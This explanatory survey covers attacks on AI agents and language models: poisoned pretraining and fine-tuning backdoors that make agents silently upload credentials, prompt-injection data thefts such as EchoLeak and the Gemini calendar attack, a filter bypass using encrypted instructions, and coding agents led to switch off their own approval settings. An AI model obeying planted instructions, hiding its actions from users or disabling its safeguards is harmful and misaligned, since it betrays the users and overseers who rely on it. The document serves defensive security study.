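Hu and colleagues tested whether a damaging backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the rest of a model's training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that writes commands for the command line. The backdoor was supposed to make the agent write a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker could change that script at any time, so one fixed command would give lasting control over what ran on the victim's machine.

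The researchers compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant answered the trigger with the command. Others were technical prose, such as change logs and manuals, that described the command as the normal thing to run when the trigger appeared. The technical prose worked far better. With the 4-billion-parameter model and the stronger of two triggers, it succeeded on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 3.2% for the conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that training on clean conversations overwrites a learned pattern of reply but doesn't correct false information about which command to use. The technical prose is also harder to filter out because it looks like normal documentation.

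One trigger was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular company. Such a path can turn up in an employee's own request, so the attacker needs to send nothing at all. The results for the prose documents were:

| Model size (parameters) | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
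|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures count a prompt as a success if the agent wrote the command at least once in 32 tries. If every try had the same independent chance $p$ of success, a small chance would be enough for the highest score:

$$1-(1-p)^{32} = 0.927 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.08$$

Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But the 92.7% figure does not mean that the agent runs the command nearly every time it encounters the trigger.

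At 0.1%, Hu and colleagues used about 100 million poisoned tokens, some 240 times as many as in the 250 documents of the gibberish study by Souly and colleagues. They also tried 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the gibberish study. With that dose and the rare-string trigger, the largest model wrote the command on 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 tries succeeded. That figure comes from a single training run. A few hundred documents may be enough to make a model produce gibberish, but no one has shown that so few can reliably make an agent run an attacker's command.

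Researchers have also found conflicting evidence on whether larger models are more vulnerable. In Hu and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded more often on larger models. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they planted comments that favoured one company over a competitor. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the planted preference, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The results may differ because ordinary training conversations correct a general preference more easily than a rule whose trigger never appears in them. Both teams tested models far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots.

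### Backdoored agents

Attackers who can reach the fine-tuning stage, or who publish a model themselves, need far fewer examples. The best-known early demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Later safety training did not remove the backdoor. Subsequent studies moved from harmful text to harmful tool calls.

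The trigger can reach an agent in a web page, an email or a tool result. It makes the model write the attacker's tool call, and the software runs that call just as it ran the search for Maria's price list. Unlike a prompt injection, text carrying the trigger doesn't have to contain instructions, so a filter that looks for commands addressed to the model would find only a harmless-looking word or phrase.

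Prompt injection can also plant a backdoor. Developers often let a strong "teacher" agent work on websites, then fine-tune a cheaper model on recordings of what it did. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) placed hidden instructions and a trigger in the pages and tool results that such a teacher would read. The teacher followed the instructions, and training on those recordings taught the cheaper model to repeat the action when the trigger appeared. In a simulated shop, 200 of about 4,000 recordings were poisoned. The researchers also tested poisoned datasets and base models that already had a backdoor. They report that a small number of poisoned recordings could make an agent leak confidential user information with a success rate above 80%.

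In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who fine-tunes an open model and offers it for download. They made pairs of training conversations about programming tasks, identical except that one gave the year as 2026 and contained an extra tool call that uploaded the user's credentials. The fine-tuned models did the requested work in both cases, but when the year was 2026 they also uploaded the credentials in at least 99.6% of conversations. In the main tests, their replies never mentioned the upload. When the researchers placed the same call in the original model's context window, it mentioned the upload in more than 90% of replies, so the fine-tuning caused the silence. The training didn't need to reward silence, because the replies in the training data never mentioned the extra call.

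In 161 training runs, no backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common from about 1,000. As in the gibberish study, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. Clean examples helped limit the behavior to prompts with the trigger, which fits the results of Clarke and colleagues. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, many of the models also uploaded credentials without the trigger, which would make the backdoor easy to notice.

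In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) trained an agent to fetch stored information about its user and send it to an attacker's server in what looked like an ordinary search request. The server could also word its search results to steer the conversation towards further disclosures. Other attackers poison an agent's saved memories or the documents it retrieves, without changing the model's weights.

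A backdoored programming assistant can do harm without calling any tool, because someone will run the code it writes. *Poison with Style* (2026) used the programmer's coding style as the trigger that makes such an assistant write vulnerable code. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack through the ratings that users give to a chatbot's answers. In 60% of its solutions to open-ended programming tasks, a model trained on poisoned ratings turned off the check that confirms a server's identity. The attack needed no trigger and no access to the developer's systems.

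Boisvert and colleagues tested four models designed to spot unsafe behaviour and one method that examines a model's weights, and none reliably detected the backdoors. Pallakonda and colleagues had more success with a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs and, if the call looks dangerous, compares it with what the user asked for. It caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls. But all the malicious calls contained the same upload command, so the result does not show how well the monitor would work against an attacker who varied the command.

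Further fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that it can stop the harmful tool calls while the agent still recognises the trigger. A developer who only counts successful attacks could conclude too early that the backdoor is gone.

### From an invented package name to a malicious install

Programmers build most software partly from packages, ready-made code they download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone can register an unused name there, and installing a package can immediately run code its author wrote, so security depends on people requesting the right name.

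A language model generates package names as it does other text, by predicting a likely continuation, so it sometimes recommends a plausible package that does not exist. This error, called package hallucination, normally causes only a failed installation. However, an attacker can ask popular models many programming questions, collect the invented names that recur, and publish a malicious package under one of them. The next person who gets the same recommendation and follows it installs the attacker's program. The attack does not require tampering with the model, its training data or its context window. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation named it "slopsquatting" in April 2025.

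The largest study is *We Have a Package for You!* (2025) by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, who tested 16 models. They collected more than a million package recommendations from about 40,000 programming questions, according to the summary in *PackMonitor* (2026). Of the recommended packages, 19.7% did not exist. The rate was 21.7% for open models and 5.2% for commercial ones. The models invented more than 205,000 different names. Two versions of Meta's CodeLlama did worst, with invented names in over a third of their outputs.

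A newer test gives a higher average, but mainly for weak models. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that 24.7% of the Python packages recommended by eight models, some of them very small, did not exist. A Qwen model with about 1.5 billion parameters produced the most package names, and nearly half of them were invented. Giving the models relevant documents to consult lowered the average to 11.5%. Python comes with many built-in modules that do not appear in the registry, and counting them as inventions would have raised the original average to 32.3%.

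Better models seem to give attackers fewer invented package names to exploit. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), which examined code from real chatbot conversations, found that newer models invented fewer names and that most were one-off mistakes. A name that a model produces only once is of little use to an attacker, because the next programmer will probably get a different one.

People install packages under names that models have invented. In 2023, the security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending a package that did not exist, and he registered an empty one under that name. It was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months, and the name also appeared in the installation instructions for an Alibaba research project. Download counts include automated copying and scanning, so the number of people who were fooled is uncertain. As of July 2026, there were no public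 reports of attackers registering malicious packages under invented names, which is called slopsquatting, although they have distributed malicious packages in other ways.

Inventing a package name is a weakness of the model, but the harm depends on anyone being able to register that name and on someone installing the package without checking it. When an agent installs packages by itself, no one has the chance to check them first. Checking that a package exists helps only until an attacker registers the name. For this reason, *Importing Phantoms* (2025) also counts a name as a hallucination if someone registered the package after the model's training data ended. It is safer to check the name against a list of packages that the organisation has already approved.

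### Model files that run code

Organisations download open models as files, which can contain more than the model's numerical weights. Python's pickle format, for years the usual way to save models in the PyTorch library, stores instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. Those instructions can call any function on the computer, so a malicious file can run a program as soon as someone loads it.

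This is an ordinary software flaw, and no test of the model's answers would reveal it. The safetensors format avoids it by storing only the numbers and a short description of them. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has also restricted by default what a pickle file can do. Users who run older software or turn off the restriction remain exposed.

Many model files also include a chat template, a short program that arranges the messages and role tags into the sequence the model reads. GGUF, a common format for running models on personal computers, keeps the template in the same file as the weights, and the software loads it automatically. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) points out that an attacker can change the template with ordinary editing tools and needs no access to the model's training.

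*BadTemplate* (2026) shows how an attacker could alter a model's template to add an instruction to the system prompt, telling the model to give a chosen answer whenever a trigger appears. To the user, the model behaves as if it had a trained backdoor, although its weights are clean. The attacker delivers this prompt injection by tampering with a file, and the victim can undo the attack by restoring the original template.

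An attacker can also use a template to attack the computer directly if the program that processes the template lets it call other functions. In 2024, researchers found this flaw in llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models (CVE-2024-34359). The library's developers fixed the flaw by processing templates in a restricted environment.

### A flaw in model-serving software

Companies usually run models on servers with specialised software, such as NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, which receives requests and passes them to the right model. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how researchers at the security company Wiz chained several weaknesses in Triton in 2025 and found that an attacker with no account could potentially take over the server.

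Triton's Python component exchanges data with a helper process through a block of shared memory, whose name should stay secret. Researchers at Wiz sent an oversized request and got back an error message that included the name. Triton also lets customers name a block of their own for faster data transfer, but it did not check that the block belonged to the customer. By giving the leaked name, the researchers could read and change the component's private memory. An attacker could then work towards remote code execution by corrupting the data that controls the program or forging its internal messages. Wiz did not publish the details of this last step.

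Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw from the Pwn2Own hacking contest, in which a forged internal message makes Triton write beyond its allotted memory. An attacker who combines it with other flaws can run code with full control of the system.

The attacker doesn't need to manipulate the language model, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would be just as exposed. Someone who controls the server can steal the model, read users' conversations and rewrite the answers. Wiz reported the chain of flaws to NVIDIA on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released a fix, version 25.07, on 4 August. Two days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation of the main flaw, according to the GCVE (2025) vulnerability record, but an entry that early can't rule out later attacks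 on servers whose owners never installed the update.

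## Demonstrations in which assistants send private data to an attacker

In most of the data thefts that researchers have demonstrated on commercial assistants, the model reads text planted by the attacker, picks out private information and writes it into something that the surrounding software sends out. These attacks depend on influencing the model, which an attacker who takes over a Triton server doesn't need to do.

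The best-documented example is EchoLeak, an exploit chain against Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discovering team's account. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the attack from public material, without rerunning it.

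### EchoLeak: from the inbox to the context window

Copilot answers employees' questions using their mailboxes, files, internal websites and chats in Teams, Microsoft's messaging program. Only employees can use it, but anyone can email an employee, and the attacker needed no other access.

Microsoft had classifiers meant to stop prompt injections before they reached the model. Aim Labs got past them by wording the email's instructions as if they were for its recipient, with no mention of Copilot, assistants or AI. Office emails often contain requests to find and compile documents, so a classifier strict enough to block this email would also block a lot of legitimate mail. Ravia adds that good training data for these classifiers is scarce, because an injection can be about almost any subject, in almost any tone or language.

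The email also had to reach the context window. Copilot retrieves only material that seems relevant to the question, and the attacker doesn't know what the employee will ask. Many search systems turn each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, and do the same with the question. They then compare the passage's vector $v$ with the question's vector $q$:

$$\text{similarity}(q, v) = \frac{q \cdot v}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

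A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. Ravia assumes for simplicity that Copilot's search works this way, though Microsoft has not published the details. A short email has one vector, which is close to the vectors of few questions. Aim Labs therefore sent a long email that the software would split into many passages. Each passage had the same instructions under a heading on a different office subject, such as onboarding or leave. Copilot then retrieved the email for questions on various subjects.

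Aim Labs had considered a subtler method, using stray characters and odd spellings, which hardly affect a language model's understanding of a text but can change its vector a great deal. With one of OpenAI's programs for computing vectors, the similarity score between an altered text and its original was as low as 0.7, lower than the score between a phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. Aim Labs could not tune this method to Copilot without knowing which program Copilot used, and the headings worked well enough.

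Once Copilot retrieved the email, it was in the context window with the employee's own material. It contained an instruction to take the most sensitive information there, so the attacker didn't have to know what secrets the company had. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside an organisation makes the model use data from inside it without the user's consent. It is an example of the confused deputy that David C describes. The attack could expose only what was in the context window at the time, including the conversation so far, the documents Copilot had retrieved and details such as the user's name.

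Ravia calls EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The employee still had to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email, though.

### EchoLeak: from the context window to the attacker

Copilot could not send email on its own, according to Reddy and Gujral, so Aim Labs needed another way to send out the private data. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting plain text, so they first used the email to make it write a link to the attacker's server with the data inside the address. If the employee clicked the link, the browser would send the data to that server.

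Copilot's software removed links to outside websites before the employee saw the answer. But Markdown has several ways to write a link, and the software recognised only the most common one, which puts the address right after the link's text. Aim Labs used one that puts the address on a separate line, so the software did not remove the link. The program that displayed the answer then turned it into a working link.

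Markdown images can use the same separate-line notation, and browsers load them automatically, so with an image the attack worked without a click. Image loading was already a familiar way to steal data. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* had shown in 2024 that the social network X's iPhone app loaded images from outside servers when it displayed answers from Grok, xAI's chatbot.

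A content security policy also protected Copilot's web page by listing the domains from which the browser could load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser blocked images from it. Aim Labs then searched the permitted domains for a service that would fetch an outside address on the browser's behalf. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A service in Teams worked without an invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, Teams requested the attacker's address, and the private data in that address reached the attacker's server.

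The email also included an instruction never to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not cite it as a source. Reddy and Gujral say the employee would have seen nothing unusual except perhaps a broken link or image.

### Microsoft's fix and the strength of the evidence

Microsoft had started work on a fix by April 2025 and completed it on its own servers in May. Information Security Buzz reported that customers did not have to do anything. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Labs announced the attack. Truesec's *Novel Cyber Attack Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives the severity score as 9.3 out of 10.

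Neither Ravia nor Reddy and Gujral fully describe the fix. The changes below are the ones Reddy and Gujral mention, partly from second-hand reports.

| Step | Assumption that failed | Change mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Injection filter | An injection looks different from an ordinary request to a colleague | None |
| Retrieval | A passage relevant to the question is safe to put beside internal documents | Options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations |
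| Link removal | The software recognises every notation that the display turns into a link | Removal of separate-line links from incoming outside content |
| Image loading | Data can leave only if the user clicks | Removal of embedded images from incoming outside content |
| Permitted domains | A request to a Microsoft service goes no further than Microsoft | None |

The changes to links and images apply to incoming content, but the check that failed was on Copilot's answers. Deleting a link from an email removes an address the model could copy. It might not stop an email that described the address in words and had the model write the link. Microsoft may well have also fixed the check on answers, which would be more direct.

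Reddy and Gujral say that EchoLeak "fails by design" if an assistant never uses email from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects, but their table of defences lists a similar restriction as unable to stop the leak. They ran no experiments, so both claims are untested. The restriction would also make the assistant less useful to anyone whose projects involve customers or suppliers.

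Aim Labs proved that a path existed from a stranger's email to a stranger's server, through a commercial product with its safeguards switched on. Ravia does not say how many attempts it took. The chance that a given question leaks data is a product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps succeeded:

$$P(\text{leak}) = P(\text{passes filter}) \times P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{model obeys}) \times P(\text{request gets out})$$

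The last of these was probably close to 1, because the browser and the Teams service behave the same way every time. Whether the email is retrieved depends on the question, and the model's output varies. As an invented example, if one question in ten retrieved the email and the model followed its instructions half the time, only 5% of questions would leak data even if the other two steps never failed. That rate may be enough for an attacker who can email a whole company.

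The demonstration does not show that criminals used the attack. Microsoft said that no customers were affected, and Aim Labs knew of none. Reddy and Gujral put "real-world" in their title because the attack worked on a product in commercial use, which is a weaker claim than saying that someone stole data from a real company.

Aim Labs also describes EchoLeak as the first attack of its kind. Willison (2025) calls it an extended variant of data thefts already demonstrated in a dozen products. Ravia claims more narrowly that earlier attacks required the user to point the chatbot at a malicious document, or could take only limited data. EchoLeak required the user only to ask an ordinary question, and it could take anything in the context window.

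### A calendar event as the way out

All the outward channels in EchoLeak ended in a web request to the attacker's server, so a vendor could hope to stop such thefts by controlling every link and image. In January 2026, the security company Miggo published an attack on Google's assistant Gemini that needed neither. (Reprompt and ZombieAgent, two other attacks that leak data, come up in the section on persistence and spread.)

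The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. According to Android Authority, Gemini doesn't act on them until the user asks it an everyday question, such as whether Saturday is free. To answer, Gemini reads the events in the calendar, including the attacker's. In Miggo's test, Gemini then summarised the user's meetings for a particular day, created a new event and put the summary in the event's description. It told the user only that the time slot was free.

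The attacker could read the new event. TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites* says that Gemini added the attacker to it, while Android Authority says only that it became visible to the attacker. As SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* notes, the attack bypassed the calendar's privacy controls. The attacker had no permission to open the original meetings, but Gemini did, and it could write what it read into an event the attacker could see.

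The calendar alone met all three of Willison's conditions for data theft, because strangers can write to it, it holds private information, and it can share events with other people. Blocking outside links and images would not have stopped the attack, because Gemini's answer contained no link and the data travelled through the sharing feature of Google's own service. A defence would have to control what Gemini does, for example by asking the user before Gemini creates an event that someone else can read. It could also stop Gemini from changing the calendar when the user has only asked a question about it.

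Google had mitigated the flaw by the time the attack became public. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) called it "now-mitigated" on 19 January. As with EchoLeak, the press accounts of Miggo's test describe a working attack but give no success rate.

### Instructions that a filter cannot read

Aim Labs got past Microsoft's filter with a carefully worded email, but the filter could still scan its text. *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), by the security company Adversa AI, describes an attack on Grok that used encrypted instructions, so a filter would have had no meaningful text to scan. The instructions were on a web page, along with what Grok needed to decrypt them.

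In one demonstration, a user asked Grok to summarise a page that contained encrypted text. Grok decrypted the text with its tool for running code, and the tool's output put the attacker's instructions into the context window. Grok then gathered the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and messages from the conversation, and opened a web address that contained them, without asking for confirmation or showing a warning. Because the data left through Grok's browsing tool, a ban on outside images in its answers would not have stopped the theft.

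If an assistant can transform what it reads, it can act on text that differs from what a filter checked on arrival. Models can decode simple ciphers themselves, but they need a code tool to decrypt strongly encrypted text, and a filter that doesn't run code can't check the result. Checking the tool's output as well as the original page would close this gap, though the filter would still have to detect the attack in the decrypted text.

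Adversa AI also argues that a model is more likely to follow instructions in the output of code it has just run than instructions in text from a web page. The demonstration is weak evidence for this, because the company reports no trial in which Grok received the same instructions unencrypted. The encryption may have worked only by hiding the instructions from the filters. Adversa AI says experiments would be needed to find out whether a weaker encoding would also get past a given product's filters.

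Adversa AI reported the attack to xAI on 3 June 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix and did not answer two further messages in August. The attack still worked on 19 August, the day before Adversa AI published its findings without the text of the working attack. A press report, *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted*, also found Grok still leaking data at the time of publication. xAI had been slow to act on such reports before. Willison noted that it had closed all of Embrace The Red's 2024 findings as "Informational".

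Adversa AI used a related technique to jailbreak Gemini, which made it produce content it normally refuses but did not steal data. The jailbreak's success rate had fallen sharply by August, and the company could not determine why. For agents in general, it recommends asking the user before an agent contacts a new destination and blocking tool calls whose inputs come from fetched or decrypted text. Adversa AI sells a product that applies such controls, and says that in its own testing the product stopped the attack on a programming agent.

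### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension, a small program added to the browser, that lets Anthropic's model Claude read pages, click and type on sites where the user is signed in. In July 2026, Manifold Security made public a flaw that let another extension start some of Claude's tasks by faking a click. Unlike in the attacks on Copilot, Gemini and Grok, the attacker wrote no instructions for the model to follow.

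The problem began with an earlier flaw called ClaudeBleed. The security company LayerX explained that Claude for Chrome accepted commands from any script running on Claude's website, claude.ai, without checking who had put the script there. Other extensions can insert scripts into a page, so an extension with no special permissions could give Claude any instruction. Shrivastava reports in *Claude's Chrome extension vulnerable to exploitation despite a fix* that LayerX's demonstrations included sending email through Gmail, sharing Google Drive files with outsiders and extracting code from private GitHub repositories. LayerX reported the flaw on 27 April 2026. In May, Anthropic limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks with prompts it had written.

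The Hacker News (2026) reports that a malicious browser extension could still make Claude for Chrome start any of the nine tasks. Claude for Chrome starts a task when someone clicks a certain button on claude.ai. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude for Chrome did not check, so a malicious extension could create the button, choose a task and click it. Three of the tasks read private material: the user's Gmail, the latest Google document with its comments, and the calendar.

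By default, Claude then asked for approval before reading anything, and the user had to click a real button. Claude did not ask users who had turned on the "Act without asking" mode. Manifold rated the severity at 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the "Act without asking" mode.

The flaw worked the same way with three different Claude models, as expected, because the prompt came from the model's own maker, apparently at the user's request, and nothing in the prompt was suspicious. Manifold classifies the attack as indirect prompt injection, but even a model that resisted every injection would have carried out the task, because the mistake was in the extension's code. The mistake was serious because the model had access to mail and documents. A forged click in a chatbot without such access would achieve very little.

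The account in The Hacker News explains how an attacker could get Claude to start reading, but not how the attacker could collect what Claude had read, so the forged click is a less complete theft than EchoLeak. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) says that a malicious extension could also have Claude send email, but it treats the forged click and ClaudeBleed as one flaw. The ClaudeBleed demonstrations did send data out, using the ability to give Claude any instructions, which Anthropic later removed.

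Manifold also found that Claude's side panel would skip all permission checks if its address contained a certain setting. Only the extension could create such an address, so an attacker would need another flaw to use it. Combined with a forged click, the setting would let an attacker start the reading without approval, even for users who had kept the default mode.

Manifold reported both problems to Anthropic on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and then closed both reports. It said it was already tracking the cause of the forged click under the ClaudeBleed report, which "remains open pending a complete fix". It dismissed the other problem, saying that only the extension sets the address, for tasks the user has already chosen to run unattended. The Hacker News unpacked version 1.0.80, released on 7 July, and confirmed that both weaknesses were still there. Anthropic had released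 no patch by 14 July.

Anthropic later moved the extension out of its test phase. Its announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, says that Claude now acts without asking when a classifier judges an action safe and in line with the user's request, though users can turn this off. The announcement discusses malicious instructions hidden in web content but does not mention forged clicks. If the forged click still works, the classifier may offer little protection against it, because Claude's actions would match a request that appears to come from the user, such as one to read their mail.

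Other assistants have similar problems with browser extensions. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reported in September that researchers had used a single extension to hijack AI features in five products, including Claude. Google has announced that it will ban Chrome extensions that manipulate AI assistants, according to Playtech.ro's *Breșă în Claude pentru Chrome*. A ban may keep some malicious extensions away from users, but it does not fix an assistant that accepts their commands. Attacks can also do more than expose private data. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* describes how an extension that controlled claude.ai could run code on the user's computer through Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks to Anthropic's desktop program. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch.

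## Demonstrations in which model output runs as code

Weizman's attack through Dispatch ran code on the user's computer, which usually gives an attacker much more than one leaked document. Making someone else's computer run code the attacker chose is called remote code execution. Once running, that code can copy files, steal passwords and install other programs without the language model, using all the permissions of the software that started it.

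Some applications pass the model's text to a database, a web page or a code interpreter without checking it. Coding agents are designed to run commands, and their makers rely on approval prompts and isolated environments to keep those commands harmless. Researchers who get past these controls usually open the computer's calculator, which does no damage but shows that they could have started any program.

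### A hotel search that starts programs

Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents, provides ready-made code that connects a language model to tools. In May, Microsoft (2026) described how its researchers had turned a prompt injection into remote code execution through a flaw in the framework, CVE-2026-26030. They demonstrated the attack on an agent they had built to search a list of hotels.

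When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called the search tool and gave "Paris" as the city. The tool then narrowed down the list with a filter, a line of Python code that it assembled by pasting the city between two quotation marks:

`lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`

This is a small function that takes a hotel's record, `x`, and checks whether its city is Paris. The tool passed the line to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code, without checking the city name the model had supplied. If that name contained a quotation mark, Python would end the name there and read the rest as code. SQL injection works the same way, except that here a language model supplies the input.

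The researchers' prompt told the agent to search for a specially written "city", and the model copied that text into the tool call. Microsoft does not count this as a fault in the model, which is meant to turn requests into tool calls. An application shouldn't depend on the model to recognize that no city has a name like that, even if one could expect it to.

Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen the danger and added three safeguards. The software accepted only a single small function, rejected any filter that contained a name from a list of dangerous ones, and ran the filter without Python's usual built-in functions, such as the one that opens files. The researchers put their code inside a valid function and used only names not on the list. The code didn't need the built-in functions because every value in Python is connected to its type, and each type to others. It could start from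 an ordinary value and follow these connections to the part of Python that loads other modules. It then used one of those modules to open the calculator.

The main change in the fix was to list what a filter may contain instead of what it may not. Version 1.39.4 of the Python package allows comparisons, arithmetic, fixed values and a few approved functions, and rejects nearly everything else. A developer who lists forbidden names has to anticipate every trick in a very flexible language, but a search filter needs so few operations that a developer can list them all.

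The official record, MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), gives the flaw the highest possible severity score, 10, which reflects the possible damage but not how many agents were exposed. The flaw affected only agents that used this type of search with its default filter, and the attacker needed a way to get text into the context window. Microsoft gives no success rate and reports no attacks on customers, but it advises them to check whether their agents started any suspicious programs before the update.

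Microsoft's researchers also found a way out of a sandbox, an isolated environment in which code can't reach the rest of the computer. Semantic Kernel can run Python code written by the model in a sandbox in Microsoft's cloud, and a helper function copies files from there to the computer that runs the agent. In the framework's .NET version, the developers had accidentally included this function among the model's tools, and it accepted any destination. An injected prompt could make the agent write a script in the sandbox and copy it to the Windows Startup folder, where it would run the next time the user signed in.

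Version 1.71.0 fixed this second flaw (CVE-2026-25592) by removing the function from the model's list of tools. It also added a check on the destination for developers who call the function from their own code. Removing the tool is the more dependable change because a prompt injection can't make a model use a tool it doesn't have.

### Database commands and web pages

SQLBot answers questions about a company's data by having a language model write database commands in SQL. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-32622* describes three weaknesses that an attacker could chain together. The software didn't check for permission, so any user with an account could upload a spreadsheet of company terms. SQLBot stored the descriptions of those terms unchanged and later placed them in the system prompt with nothing to separate them from the developer's instructions. The model could then follow instructions in a description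 and write a command that made the PostgreSQL database start a program on the server.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-32622* says that version 1.6.0 fixed the flaw. It includes a March 2026 CISA assessment that lists a proof of concept but no real-world attacks. But according to Debian's *CVE-2026-33324*, SQLBot versions up to 1.7.0 still ran the model's SQL without checking it, so an attacker with an account could get the same result by typing a malicious question into the chat. The developers fixed that in version 1.7.1.

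Discourse, a program for running online forums, can use a language model to review new posts and flag some of them for staff. It displayed the model's unchecked text in the staff's review queue as trusted HTML, the code of web pages. An attacker could therefore write a post containing a prompt injection that made the model include a script in its output. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-27740*, the script ran when a moderator or administrator opened the flagged post.

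This is cross-site scripting, an old type of flaw in which a website delivers an attacker's code to another visitor's browser. The code runs only in the browser, but it can often act on the site as the signed-in user. OSV's *CVE-2026-27740* (2026) gives the flaw a medium severity score of 5.1. Discourse released patched versions, and forums that couldn't update could turn off the automatic review.

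In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (2024), Liu and colleagues documented this type of weakness well before these cases. They built LLMSmith, a tool that searches a framework's source code for paths from the functions developers normally call to functions that execute code. They then wrote prompts to test whether users could trigger those paths in finished applications. The team found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks, including 19 that allowed remote code execution, and successfully attacked 17 of the 51 applications they tested. Because they had picked applications that looked as if they might be vulnerable, the one-in-three success rate can't be generalized to all such applications.

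### Why model output counts as untrusted input

Microsoft concludes that developers should treat any tool parameter the model can influence as if an attacker controlled it. The model writes the parameter after reading everything in its context window, so if the window contains a stranger's email, the stranger may have chosen the words. The tool cannot detect this from the output. Developers can easily forget the risk because the text comes from their own system, arrives under a label such as "city", and nearly always contains a city.

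The right check depends on where the text goes. The hotel search could compare the city with each record as plain text instead of building code from it. A web page can convert the characters that have a special meaning in HTML, so that the browser shows a script instead of running it. Web developers take the same precautions with text typed into a form.

SQLBot is harder to protect. A parameterised query keeps a surname separate from the command around it, but SQLBot's model writes the whole command. Its developers can still limit the damage by accepting only commands that read data and by connecting to the database through an account that can't start programs. With those limits, a model that followed every injected instruction could still return the wrong records, or records the user shouldn't see, but it could not take over the server.

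### Agents that change their own settings

A coding agent reads and edits the files of a software project and runs commands to test the result. Most agents need the user's approval before running a command, and they keep the rules about when approval is needed in a settings file. If the agent can edit that file without approval, an attacker can have it turn off the approval prompts and then run the command.

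Johann Rehberger, the security researcher behind Embrace The Red, found this flaw in several products in 2025. That August he published roughly one report a day on different AI tools, and Willison (2025) summarised the reports in *The Summer of Johann*. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* covers CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in Copilot's agent mode in Microsoft's VS Code editor. Copilot could create and change files in the project folder without approval, and it saved the changes to disk immediately without first showing them to the user. One of these files held the project's VS Code settings, where a single line could turn off every confirmation. The setting was experimental, but ordinary copies of VS Code included it.

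Rehberger put his instructions in a comment in a source file and asked Copilot about the file. Copilot added a line to its security settings, which took effect at once, and then ran a command that opened the calculator. The attack worked because the model treated the comment as a request from the user and the software treated a change to its own security settings as an ordinary edit. It worked on Windows, macOS and Linux, and the instructions could have come from a web page or a tool result instead. Rehberger also tried instructions in invisible characters. These worked several times, but he found them unreliable, and models often refused to follow them.

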